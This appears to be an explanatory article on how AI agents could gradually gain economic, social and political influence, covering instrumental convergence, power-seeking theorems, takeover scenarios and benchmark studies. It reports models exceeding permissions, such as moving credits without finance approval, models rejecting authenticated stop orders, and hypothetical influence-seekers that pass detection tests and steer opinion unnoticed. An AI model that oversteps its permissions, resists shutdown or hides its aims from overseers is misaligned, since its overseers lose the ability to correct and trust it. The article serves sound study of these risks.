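# How AI systems could gain economic, social and political influence by steering outcomes

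## What does it mean for an AI to gain power by steering outcomes?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly do tasks as well as answer questions. They place orders, send email and manage projects, and some researchers think such systems could come to hold real economic, social and political influence. Much of the writing on this describes hacking, weapons or an escape from a laboratory. AI systems could also gain influence in a less dramatic way, by doing only what ordinary companies already do.

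Suppose an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction, runs a business for twenty years. It reinvests each year's profit, hires people, buys a few rivals and pays lobbyists to argue for rules that suit it. It breaks no law. By the end, several thousand households live on the wages it pays, and ministers consult it before they change the rules of its industry. The agent has gained power, though nothing it did on any single day looked like seizing it.

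### What an agent can do today

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a real but much less impressive AI-run business, a San Francisco shop called Andon Market. Andon Labs, the startup behind it, rented the premises for three years and put an AI agent named Luna in charge, with a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access. Luna's only instruction was to set up a shop there and run it profitably. Luna picked the stock, set the prices and hours, commissioned a muralist and hired staff. By August 2026 the shop had made sales but no profit. Luna had also written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker who came late to 17 of 23 shifts got warnings and extra training, but nothing more until lab staff told Luna to look up its own rules. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker, and lab staff reviewed the recommendation and carried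 it out.

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for the startup, which is a fair reason to discount some of what the founders say about it. The AI's mistakes are probably better evidence, since a company has less to gain from inventing them. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, repeats the lab's account of a second agent, which ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove.

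Such an agent is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. On its own, the model only writes text. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) explains how it becomes an agent: a user states an objective in plain language, the model drafts a plan, and surrounding software carries out the plan and feeds the results back so that the plan can change. The agent's reach depends on what people connect to it. Luna has tools (security cameras, a phone line and a web connection), accounts (email and the card) and a memory of stored notes that it can search.

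An agent can also get help from other agents. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each Andon Labs business has a lead agent, with sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics. A developer could fill all these roles with copies of one model. Coordination is still unreliable, though. When about 25 journalists flooded another Andon Labs agent with requests, it recorded purchases it had not made, then ordered everything the night before the event.

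### Steering, influence and power

Outcome steering means choosing actions because they make a particular state of the world more likely, and correcting course when events drift away from it. The online essay *Steering systems* illustrates the idea with Stockfish, a chess program. Stockfish steers towards checkmate at both level 1 and level 9, but reaches it far more reliably at level 9. So a system's goal is separate from its skill at reaching it, and a system can steer very well even if its makers have got the goal badly wrong.

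Thermostats also correct drift, but Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, leaves them out because they do not plan with a model of the world. Carlsmith counts a system as planning if we can predict its behaviour well enough by describing it as picking the action that leads to its preferred result. The system does not have to be conscious or want things the way a person does.

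*Steering systems* contrasts the chess program, which can only move pieces, with a person alone in a room with a computer and an instruction such as "construct a house at the following address". The person doesn't need to know how to lay bricks. They can get a remote programming job and use the salary to pay builders. This example illustrates most of the worry about AI and ordinary influence, because a system that can earn and spend money can bring about things it cannot do itself.

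Influence is the ability to change what happens, including what other people do or believe. Power is influence that is large, lasting and usable for many purposes. A navigation app that changes the route of half the cars in a city every morning has a lot of influence but little power in this sense, because its influence can't be used for anything else. Carlsmith also emphasizes general use, defining power as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives.

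Philosophers also distinguish "power to", the ability to do things, from "power over", the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) describes three ways Alice can have power over Bob. She can harm or benefit him directly, change his options (for example, by threatening him), or change what he believes and wants. Lazar measures this power by its degree, how much of Bob's life it covers, and how many people are subject to it. The number of people matters a lot for AI. In an evenly split electorate, a system that shifted each voter's likelihood of choosing a candidate by a fraction of a per cent would have almost no power over any one voter but might still decide the election.

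Power to and power over also differ in who loses. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that when one party gains illegitimate power over another, the second loses something by definition. Power to can grow without anyone losing. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and the patients gain too. So AI systems' growing ability to get things done does not by itself take anything away from people. Anyone who thinks it will needs a further reason, such as competition for scarce land and energy, or an AI's use of its new abilities to control people. Even then, the control may be mild. Bales notes that an AI could direct human labour by growing wealthy and hiring people, and that such jobs might leave them better able to build the lives they want.

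Money is the clearest example of flexible influence, meaning influence that its holder can decide how to use later. By paying wages, its holder can turn "power to" (the ability to do things) into "power over" (control over what other people do). But money buys only what somebody is able and willing to sell. In 1700, for example, no amount of money could have bought a vaccine. Public office is also flexible, because officials rule on questions nobody had thought of when they were appointed, although their terms end and they cannot sell their posts. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) and finds AI most visible today in the epistemic and narrative kinds, which concern what people know and which stories they hear. These are less flexible than money, but they can be converted into other kinds of power. For example,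 whoever holds data can trade on it or choose which evidence a policymaker sees.

Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep power, whether as an end or as a means. Harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during storms. This harms people, but the system is not seeking power. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted attempts to remove it from the grid.

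Some definitions are narrower. *SysAdmin* (2026) tests whether AI models acting as system administrators use no more access than the job requires, and it counts an action as power-seeking only if it does nothing to advance the goal a human has set. By that standard, an agent told to make a profit is not seeking power when it accumulates capital for twenty years. A model could therefore get a perfect score on such a test and still behave like the firm in the opening example.

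### The argument in six steps

The case for expecting AI systems to gain influence by ordinary means has six steps. Each step is followed by the later question or questions that test it.

1. Some AI systems will steer towards outcomes over long periods. *How much does consistency help?*
2. Influence helps with most outcomes, so such systems will often have a reason to gather it. *Why would an AI gather influence, and why gradually?*
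3. The ordinary means of gaining influence (earning, hiring, persuading, winning trust) are open to them. *Can an AI own money and pay people to act for it?* and *How could AI gain standing in social life and politics?*
4. They may use these means better than people do. *Can AI earn more than people and firms do?* and *How well does AI change people's minds?*
5. They can keep what they gain and build on it. *How do these routes compare with the influence of powerful people?*
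6. So their share of all influence could grow. *Could the rest of society match or stop it?*

The argument above follows the layout of Carlsmith's report, which sets out six premises ending in an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith put the chance of the whole chain at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later. The conditions here are easier to meet, but the conclusion is weaker. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires AI systems to seek power in unintended ways that do on the order of a trillion dollars of damage, while the patient firm does no damage that a court would recognise. Step 6 does not involve a catastrophe, or even a majority share.

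Step 1 is a stronger assumption than it looks. Many useful systems have what Bales calls narrowly-scoped goals, such as advising within the next minute on whether to make one stock trade, and great wealth wouldn't help them achieve those goals. The argument concerns systems with broad goals, such as making money with no limit on when or how much. Bales treats it as an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop such goals. Luna's instruction to make a profit is fairly broad as written, but Luna lost its own attendance policy, which suggests it is not yet steering outcomes over twenty years.

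Step 2 rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give reasons to pursue the same means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a thing can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other things matter too. This objection is a serious problem for arguments that end in AI systems overthrowing humanity, but less of a problem for the argument from ordinary means. Thorstad grants that most people pursue money to some degree, and mentions hoping to be paid every month. The patient firm seeks no more than that in any given month, so the scruples that rule out bank robbery may never constrain it.

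Steps 5 and 6 depend on growth rates. If AI-held wealth starts at one millionth of everyone else's and grows ten percentage points a year faster, compounding continuously, it catches up after ln(1,000,000) ÷ 0.10 years, or about 138. With a gap of fifty points, it takes about 28 years. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how much depends on the size of the gap and on its lasting for decades despite taxes, lawsuits, bad investments and imitators. Step 6 refers to a share because everyone's wealth can rise in this calculation while the human part of the total shrinks. A population could therefore grow richer every year and have less and less influence over what happens.

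### Whose influence is growing?

People who discuss "AI power" often have different things in mind, and the same firm can illustrate all of them.

If the firm has an owner who can replace the agent, take out the profits and tell the lobbyists which laws to push for, the owner holds the power and the agent is a tool, however clever it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) classifies such cases as concentration of power and stresses that they can arise when the technology behaves exactly as its operators intend. Making AI more obedient does not prevent this, and it would help an owner with bad intentions.

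If the founder dies and the shares sit in a trust that nobody supervises, the agent can keep running the firm. Lazar offers a rough test for whether a system holds power itself: it can substantially affect people, it could have acted otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls it. The agent would then pass this test while still following the founder's instruction. An AI can therefore gain influence for its own aims without rebelling, if "its own" means only that nobody is in a position to revise them. The more familiar worry is misaligned AI, whose aims differ from what its developers or users intend, perhaps because training went wrong in a way they did not notice. Bales reserves the word "takeover" for AI systems that actively seize power and disempower humanity in the process.

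People could also lose influence without any person or machine seeking it. Suppose ten thousand firms hand their management to AI agents because agents are cheaper, and every agent has modest aims and a conscientious owner. Human decisions may still matter less each year as agents take over the work and the whole system becomes too complex for people to understand or shape, a possibility Bales raises. Looking for a scheming system would not reveal this problem, because none of the agents is scheming. The slow version of this loss is usually called gradual disempowerment.

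Real cases can gradually shift from one of these to another. Andon Labs holds the lease on Luna's shop, employs the staff and could cancel the card at any time, so for now the lab holds what little power there is. That would begin to change if the lab came to depend on the shop's income and no longer understood how the shop made it.

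## Why would an AI gather influence, and why gradually?

One AI agent might have the goal of restoring a polluted river, and another the goal of getting more people to play the harpsichord. These goals have almost nothing in common, yet both agents would do better with money and access to officials, and neither could do anything once somebody switched it off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, where agents with different goals benefit from many of the same things.

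The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known form in 2012. Thorstad's bank-robbery example challenges the thesis's inference that because certain means would help with most goals, most intelligent agents will pursue them. Whether that inference holds for a particular AI depends on how the AI plans, what it cares about and what other options it has.

### When seeking power makes sense for an AI

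In an essay written after the 2021 report, Carlsmith describes three kinds of prerequisites for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended. Most of his analysis also applies to lawful influence.

The agency prerequisites are that the AI makes plans, acts on them, sticks to them long enough to carry them out, and thinks of gaining power as an option. Any of these can fail. For example, a language model may be able to write a good plan without that plan determining what it does, or it may drop the plan halfway (*How much does consistency help?* looks at how steadily models hold their aims).

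To meet the motivation prerequisites, an AI has to care at least a little about outcomes in the world, including outcomes far enough away that it has time to gain power and then use it. In Carlsmith's example, an AI has a coding task due in ten minutes. Extra computers would help in principle, but it has no time to get them. An AI that cares only about finishing its current short task fails this condition however clever it is, and plenty of useful commercial work consists of such tasks. Other work, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a pension, involves longer-term outcomes. An AI could also come to care about the distant future by accident, for example if training leaves it with an idea of harmlessness that extends that far.

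The incentive prerequisites are the ones Carlsmith thinks people most often skip. Power may be useful to an AI and still not be worth the trouble. Carlsmith compares an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with a 50% chance of getting away with it and a life on the run if she does. A simplified version of the choice is that she should steal only if

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

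where p is the chance of success, A is how much she values the money, I is how much she dislikes the lying and stealing, F is how bad failure would be, and S is how good it is to carry on as normal. Suppose A is 10, I is 4, F is 12 and S is 1. At p = 0.5 the left side comes to −3, so she stays at her desk. At p = 0.9 it comes to 4.2, and the theft pays.

The same formula can be applied to honest expansion, such as an AI shopkeeper saving its profits to open a second shop. The agent has little to feel inhibited about, so I is close to zero. If the attempt fails, it loses only a deposit, so F is small. It also keeps its present position while it tries, so it gives up almost nothing of S. Even a modest A is then enough. Small lawful gains therefore pass the test under conditions where a grab for power fails it, which is probably the best reason to expect influence to build up gradually, if it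 builds up at all.

Carlsmith notes that the classic takeover story avoids this calculation by assuming an AI so superior that it could take over easily and in many ways. Such an AI has little reason to worry about failing, and it can probably find a way to take over that it has few objections to. Without that assumption, the case for going rogue is much less clear.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

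Some researchers have tried to turn instrumental convergence into mathematics. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model an agent moves between a finite number of states, and each state carries a reward. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward that a perfect agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. A state therefore has more power if an agent could do well from there whatever its goal was.

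"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, under certain conditions, the action that keeps more options open is the best one for most ways of assigning rewards. For example, suppose an agent can either switch off permanently or stay on and settle in any one of three other permanent states. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. Being off has the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, a perfect agent stays on because the highest reward is in a state it can reach only by staying on.

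*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the result from perfect agents to a wide range of decision procedures that someone could redirect towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies it to trained systems, assuming that they optimise the reward they got in training. The theorems do not establish this strong assumption.

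Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five objections. The most important, in my-side-versus-yours terms, is about who picks the goals.

The theorems count every possible reward function, but developers choose reward functions carefully. Thorstad imagines someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If the moral values of these four acts were shuffled, helping would usually not rank highest, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to mug her.

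Thorstad's "Dreamland" example replaces the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can count sheep for ever but which it can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so the theorem implies that most agents should enter it. Someone might reply that a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is no better than being off, but in that case we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either. And if agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them harmless.

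An older theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares has a similar weakness. They divide the universe into regions and show that an agent will strip a region of resources whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose by harming that region. Thorstad answers that designers decide how much the agent cares about the region where people live, and that if they make it care enough, resources flow towards people.

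Tarsney takes a view in between, defining power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. An agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose a position that allows everything another allows and more. If the position widens the range in every direction, as extra money roughly does, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

But most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all the options and still predict what such agents will do. Which option gives more power depends on what the agent wants. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other nine is certain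 to get an outcome it likes with the veto, but has an 11/12 chance with the boost. An agent that loves one outcome and is indifferent to the rest has a 1/9 chance of getting it with the veto and a 1/4 chance with the boost.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting an agent's behaviour when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. It is much less useful in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life. AI systems gaining ordinary influence would be operating in that kind of world. So the theory gives some reason to expect an AI with long-range goals to want spare money, but very little reason to expect it to lobby ministers.

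### How selection could favour influence

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a different argument in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Training a model involves trying huge numbers of small variations in its behaviour and keeping the ones that score well. A system seeking influence would also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to get it. Developers couldn't use scores alone to tell it apart from a system that is simply trying to do the job.

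Christiano compares AI systems that gather influence to companies obsessed with growth and to corrupt bureaucrats. Patterns that expand their own influence tend to become more common unless something suppresses them, even if nobody designed them. This could also happen outside a laboratory if engineers use trial and error to build a better automated company.

Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. One reason to worry is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. One reason for reassurance is that training changes successful systems in small steps, so a model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its scores. Thorstad's objection to counting goals also applies to the reason for worry. It has less force against the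 argument about competition, which depends on which systems spread rather than on how many goals are possible.

This argument also predicts a gradual start. Early on, Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to gain ground mostly by being useful and looking harmless: they make money for their owners, or give sensible policy advice so that more people consult them. The end may be abrupt, however. Once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, those systems would have less reason to keep behaving well. (Christiano has also proposed the strategy-stealing assumption, a reason to think people could keep up, which *Could the rest of society match or stop it?* examines.)

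*Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, looks at how such motives could arise in current training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. A model trained this way might come to care about the reward itself. The essay argues that several similar motives are about as plausible, and groups models with these motives as "fitness-seekers". One kind, the influence-seeker, wants whatever gets it selected for use. "Influence" here means only influence over how the deployed AI behaves, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere.

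An influence-seeker differs from a "schemer", which wants to be selected for the sake of some further long-term goal. A schemer needs the extra step of reasoning that doing well now will serve that goal later. If this reasoning doesn't affect behaviour during training, it may fade and leave only the drive to be selected.

The essay's most worrying point is that an influence-seeking model could escape detection. Suppose developers put a model in a sealed environment and honestly offer it full control of its own reward. A model that cares only about reward should accept, and so reveal its motive, if it believes the offer. An influence-seeker should refuse, because accepting might prevent its deployment. If developers keep retraining until no model fails the test, they may end up with a good model or one that has merely learned to pass. Competition makes this worse because developers who don't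 keep retraining must either release a model with visible problems or fall behind.

The essay argues that this could happen but calls it far from certain. It points to signs of reward-seeking in some current models but cites no known influence-seeker. An influence-seeker also cares mainly about the period over which developers might replace it, so it would have no obvious interest in a twenty-year plan. The essay suggests this could change once a model's place is secure, because even a slight concern for its later influence would then count for more in its decisions.

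### A small share or a gamble on everything

In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Katja Grace (2024) guesses that anything with more power than an ordinary person, but not enough to take over the world, would do better to pursue its goals openly than to hide them until it could win outright. Discussions of AI takeover often assume that an AI with strange goals would hide them. Suppose an AI wants there to be red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could stay silent and hope to become all-powerful, or it could design a flag, coin some slang or make videos. If it talks to billions of people every day, it could also treat stripes as the tasteful choice. These methods could work because people's surface preferences change all the time, as they did from opera to rock'n'roll.

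Grace compares trying to take over the whole world with taking over 1% of it, which might be worth about 1% of the future. If each additional part of the future is worth the same to the AI, a secure 1% share is worth more than any gamble with less than a 1% chance of winning everything. Grace gives no odds for takeover, and which option is better depends heavily on what the AI values, as these illustrative cases show.

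| Assumption about the AI's goals or prospects | Chance of takeover at which the gamble wins |
|---|---|
| Every extra share is worth the same, and failure leaves nothing | Above 1% |
| As above, but failure is as bad as losing a tenth of everything | Above 10% |
| Early gains matter most (value is the square root of the share) | Above 10% |
| A 1% share has only a one-in-five chance of lasting | Above 0.2% |
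| Anything less than total control is worthless, and failure costs nothing | Any chance at all |

An AI that would enjoy a few more stripes should take the small share, while one that can't tolerate a single unstriped object anywhere should gamble. Grace also considers the worry that a small share will eventually disappear in a long struggle between competing values. If somebody does end up with everything, it could be the holder of the 1%, and Grace sees no obvious reason to put the chance of that above or below 1%.

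The weak point in this argument is that the small share may not be certain. A person with odd tastes can write a blog post about them and still have them the next day, but developers who notice odd tastes in a model can retrain it. If they do, the AI might gain nothing by speaking openly and lose its goal as well. That gives it a reason to keep quiet, though not necessarily to gamble. It could earn money lawfully, say nothing about what the money is for, and decide later what to do.

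If Grace is right, attempts to shift human values could come well before any AI is able to take over, and they would be easier to see than a hidden plot. They might do great harm or hardly any. For example, people who like chatting to each other may not lose much if the emoji they use are also ones an AI prefers.

### Do current models seek power unasked?

MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, scored AI agents on the choices they made in text adventure games. It is now mainly of historical interest, because the models it tested are several generations old and fictional settings encourage models to role-play. Newer tests use realistic tasks.

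*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team is short of cloud-computing credits, and the model can move some from another team without the approval that the finance rules require. Each model did eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), including some in which the rules allowed it. Two Gemini models were responsible for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

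Models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official route was open, and in 37 of 210 when the researchers blocked that route. Telling models that the stakes were critical made no difference. Where the rules allowed the shortcut, making it useless for the task cut its use by 7.6 percentage points. So models do respond to how useful a shortcut is, as instrumental convergence predicts, but they were trying to finish the task, and in most cases they tried the official route first. When that route was blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and noted that finance would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

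*SysAdmin* found similarly low rates of power-seeking. It ran seven models through 2,800 system-administration tasks and, after correcting for errors by the AI judge, put the rate at between 0% and 5.56%, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but the researchers think some of it reflects confusion, since the model often started later tasks before anyone had assigned them. Tasks that took 16 to 20 turns had a rate of 8.7%, compared with 1.0% for those that took five or fewer.

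Two other results from the same study are harder to interpret. When the researchers sent an emergency order to stop work, with the correct security code, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected it 60 to 70% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 40% of the time. Both models said they doubted that the order was genuine, which is often a sensible reaction to such a message, so the rejections may not have been resistance to shutdown. In some runs, Opus also learned that it would be terminated if its pass rate fell below 70%. It often went back to repair tasks it had failed earlier, and openly gave the threat of termination as its reason. An AI that protects its position by doing better work is hard to tell apart from a conscientious one, which is the difficulty Christiano described.

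Pressure can change how models behave. *PropensityBench* (2025) offers models simulated dangerous tools and raises the pressure in steps, for example by moving a deadline from more than six months away to less than an hour. According to a summary by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models under pressure often chose the high-risk tools. These scenarios are more extreme than ordinary office work, so the results are better evidence of what models might do in a crisis than of what they do on a normal day.

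*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) offers some evidence on whether training itself favours these motives. The study put the same 76 prompts to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3, a small open model, as it went through training. The share of answers that included reasoning about goals such as avoiding shutdown was 25.0% at the start, rose to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8% by the end. Under simple versions of the selection argument, the share should have risen steadily. However, the study scored the model's written answers, not its actions, and the two AI judges agreed on only 55% of answers at the peak. The reinforcement learning also used problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, where influence over other people is of little use.

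None of these studies covers the strongest models of December 2026, and all of them are short. *SysAdmin* allowed at most 25 turns per task and ten tasks in a row, and suggests that future tests should last days or weeks so that small gains in control have time to add up. Luna, an AI shopkeeper with a three-year lease, comes closer to that than any of the benchmarks, but it has not yet made a profit that it could save.

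## How much does consistency help?

Small gains in control can add up over months or years if they all point the same way. Basic statistics explains why, and also shows that a weak, steady influence beats stronger ones only under demanding conditions.

Suppose a town has argued for decades about cars in its centre, and a score measures which way opinion leans. Every day, accidents, elections and rumours move the score about 1 point up or down at random. An AI agent that advises the council also moves the score 0.05 points a day, always towards fewer cars.

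Nobody could notice the agent's push on any single day. But after t days it has added 0.05 × t points, while the random moves have partly cancelled out. If each day's random move is independent of the others, their typical total (the standard deviation) grows only with the square root of t. The two totals are equal after 400 days, when 0.05 × t = √t = 20 points.

| Days | Total from the steady push | Typical total from random moves | Chance that the score is above where it began |
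|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 52% |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 69% |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 84% |
| 1,600 | 80 | 40 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 100 | Almost certain |

Consistency makes up for a weak push only to a point. In general, the push catches up with random noise after (noise ÷ push)² days, so halving the push makes the wait four times as long. If the noise is 1 point a day, a push of 0.005 points a day would need 40,000 days, or about 110 years.

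Mistakes greatly increase the time an agent needs to catch up, for the same reason. An agent that pushes the wrong way on 25% of days has half the net effect and needs 1,600 days. If it pushes the wrong way on 40% of days, it needs 10,000.

The agent has even less influence if its aim keeps changing. Suppose that every 100 days it picks a new aim, equally likely to favour more cars or fewer. Its own pushes now tend to cancel out too, and their typical total is 0.5 × √t, which stays at half the noise however much time passes. In this example, the agent would have to keep each aim for about 400 days for its effects to match the noise.

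The town may also resist. If the score falls back towards its usual level by 1% of the gap each day, the steady push never raises it by more than 5 points, however long it continues, while the random moves keep it wandering by about 7 points either way. This is probably a reason to expect steadiness to matter more for wealth, where gains can be saved and earn interest, than for opinion, where people can change their minds back.

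The same calculation applies to anyone trying to detect the push by watching the score. The total push takes 1,600 days to reach twice the noise, and by then it has moved the score by 80 points. But someone who reads the agent's advice could see within a few weeks that it always favours the same side.

### A small bloc in a large electorate

The same reasoning applies across people instead of days. In *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946), Lionel Penrose considered a bloc whose members always vote the same way while everyone else votes at random.

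Let n people each toss a coin to decide how to vote, and count every yes as +1 and every no as −1. Their typical total is √n. A bloc of b people who all vote yes wins unless the others' total falls below −b, so its chance of winning is about

Φ(b/√n)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a quantity following a bell curve comes out less than x standard deviations above its average. With 10,000 random voters and a bloc of 100, this is Φ(1), or 84%. About 1% of the electorate gets its way five times in six.

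Some of this gain in influence is a loss for other voters. Gelman and Katz prove that when everyone votes at random, forming a coalition raises its members' chance of casting the deciding vote but lowers the average chance across all voters.

The result depends heavily on the other voters being independent, but real voters live through the same recessions and read the same news. Suppose the other 10,000 share a common swing with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A typical swing then leaves 52% or 48% of them voting yes, which changes the margin by 400 votes. The coin tosses add their own standard deviation of 100 votes, bringing the combined standard deviation to about 412. The bloc's chance of winning falls to Φ(100/412), or about 60%.

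The difference is greater in larger electorates. Among a million independent voters, a bloc of 1,000 still wins 84% of the time. With the common swing, it wins 51% of the time, barely better than having no bloc, and would need about 40,000 members to reach 84%.

Copies of one AI model can make many small decisions alongside people, such as which loan applications to approve. If the copies always lean the same way and the people disagree in unrelated ways, the copies could decide a surprisingly large share of close cases. They would decide far fewer if the people's judgments were also correlated.

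### Experiments with stubborn minorities

In Penrose's model, nobody changes their mind. In real groups, a consistent minority might also win people over, and psychologists have tested this since the 1960s.

In *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority*, Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) showed groups of six women 36 slides, all of them blue. Two women in each group were working for the experimenters. When those two called every slide green, the other women said "green" in 8.42% of their answers, and about a third of them said it at least once. When the two said "green" for 24 slides and "blue" for 12, the others said "green" in 1.25% of their answers. In groups without the two, the rate was 0.25%.

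If only the net number of pushes mattered, the wavering pair should have had a third of the consistent pair's effect, since 24 minus 12 is a third of 36, but they had about a seventh. People may have taken steadiness as a sign that the pair had seen something real. Even the consistent pair, who made up a third of each group, changed fewer than one answer in ten.

*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a minority could overturn a group's established habit. In ten online groups of 20 to 30 people, members met in pairs to name a face in a picture, and earned money when both chose the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the experimenters added people who always used the same alternative. Minorities larger than about 25% got the group to switch to their name, while smaller ones failed, and in one case a single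 extra person made the difference between failure and success.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, played a similar game with groups of 24 or 48 language-model agents. In each round, two agents each picked a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last few rounds, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. After a group had agreed on a letter, some agents began to use the other one every time.

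The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. With Llama 3, one committed agent in a group of 48 was enough. Llama 2 groups kept using a favoured letter until two-thirds of the agents were working against it. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned one letter without any committed agents, because the model strongly favoured the alternative.

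There is no general rule that a quarter of a group is enough. Ashery and colleagues also cite real-world estimates ranging from 0.3% for some changes in language and social habits to 30–40% for attitudes to gender in company leadership. It matters that players in both naming games were rewarded only for matching and had no reason to care which name won, so they lost nothing by following the minority once its choice was common enough. A council deciding whether to ban cars does have reason to care about the outcome, because it answers to shopkeepers and commuters.

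In all three experiments, the researchers also decided in advance who would be stubborn, so the models in the letter game did not choose to hold out for a letter. The experiments don't show whether AI systems would hold to an aim over a long period.

### Can AI agents keep to an aim?

Agents can handle longer tasks than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the best public models now complete about half of tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

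METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is, and that agents often finish several times faster than people. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can work alone for 27 hours. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task either, because the problems are unrelated.

A steady push could be more like the thousand separate problems than one long task. An agent that gives a council slightly slanted advice every morning for 27 years does about 10,000 short tasks, and it doesn't need to remember the previous one if its instructions stay the same. The ability to do long tasks matters more for outcome steering, where the agent has to notice that events have drifted and work out what to change. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes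 new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

Failure also affects the two kinds of work very differently. If a plan has ten stages, the agent completes each one half the time, and any failure ruins the whole plan, then the plan succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If the ten stages are instead separate projects that each help a little, the same agent gets about half of the possible benefit. Gradual influence can therefore suit an unreliable agent much better than an elaborate plot, as long as its failures only waste effort.

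The horizon figures are rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of treating the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

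A more serious objection is that the test tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's benchmark with what OpenAI and Google have reported about AI use inside their own companies. The benchmark estimate for the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI also tried six models on its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

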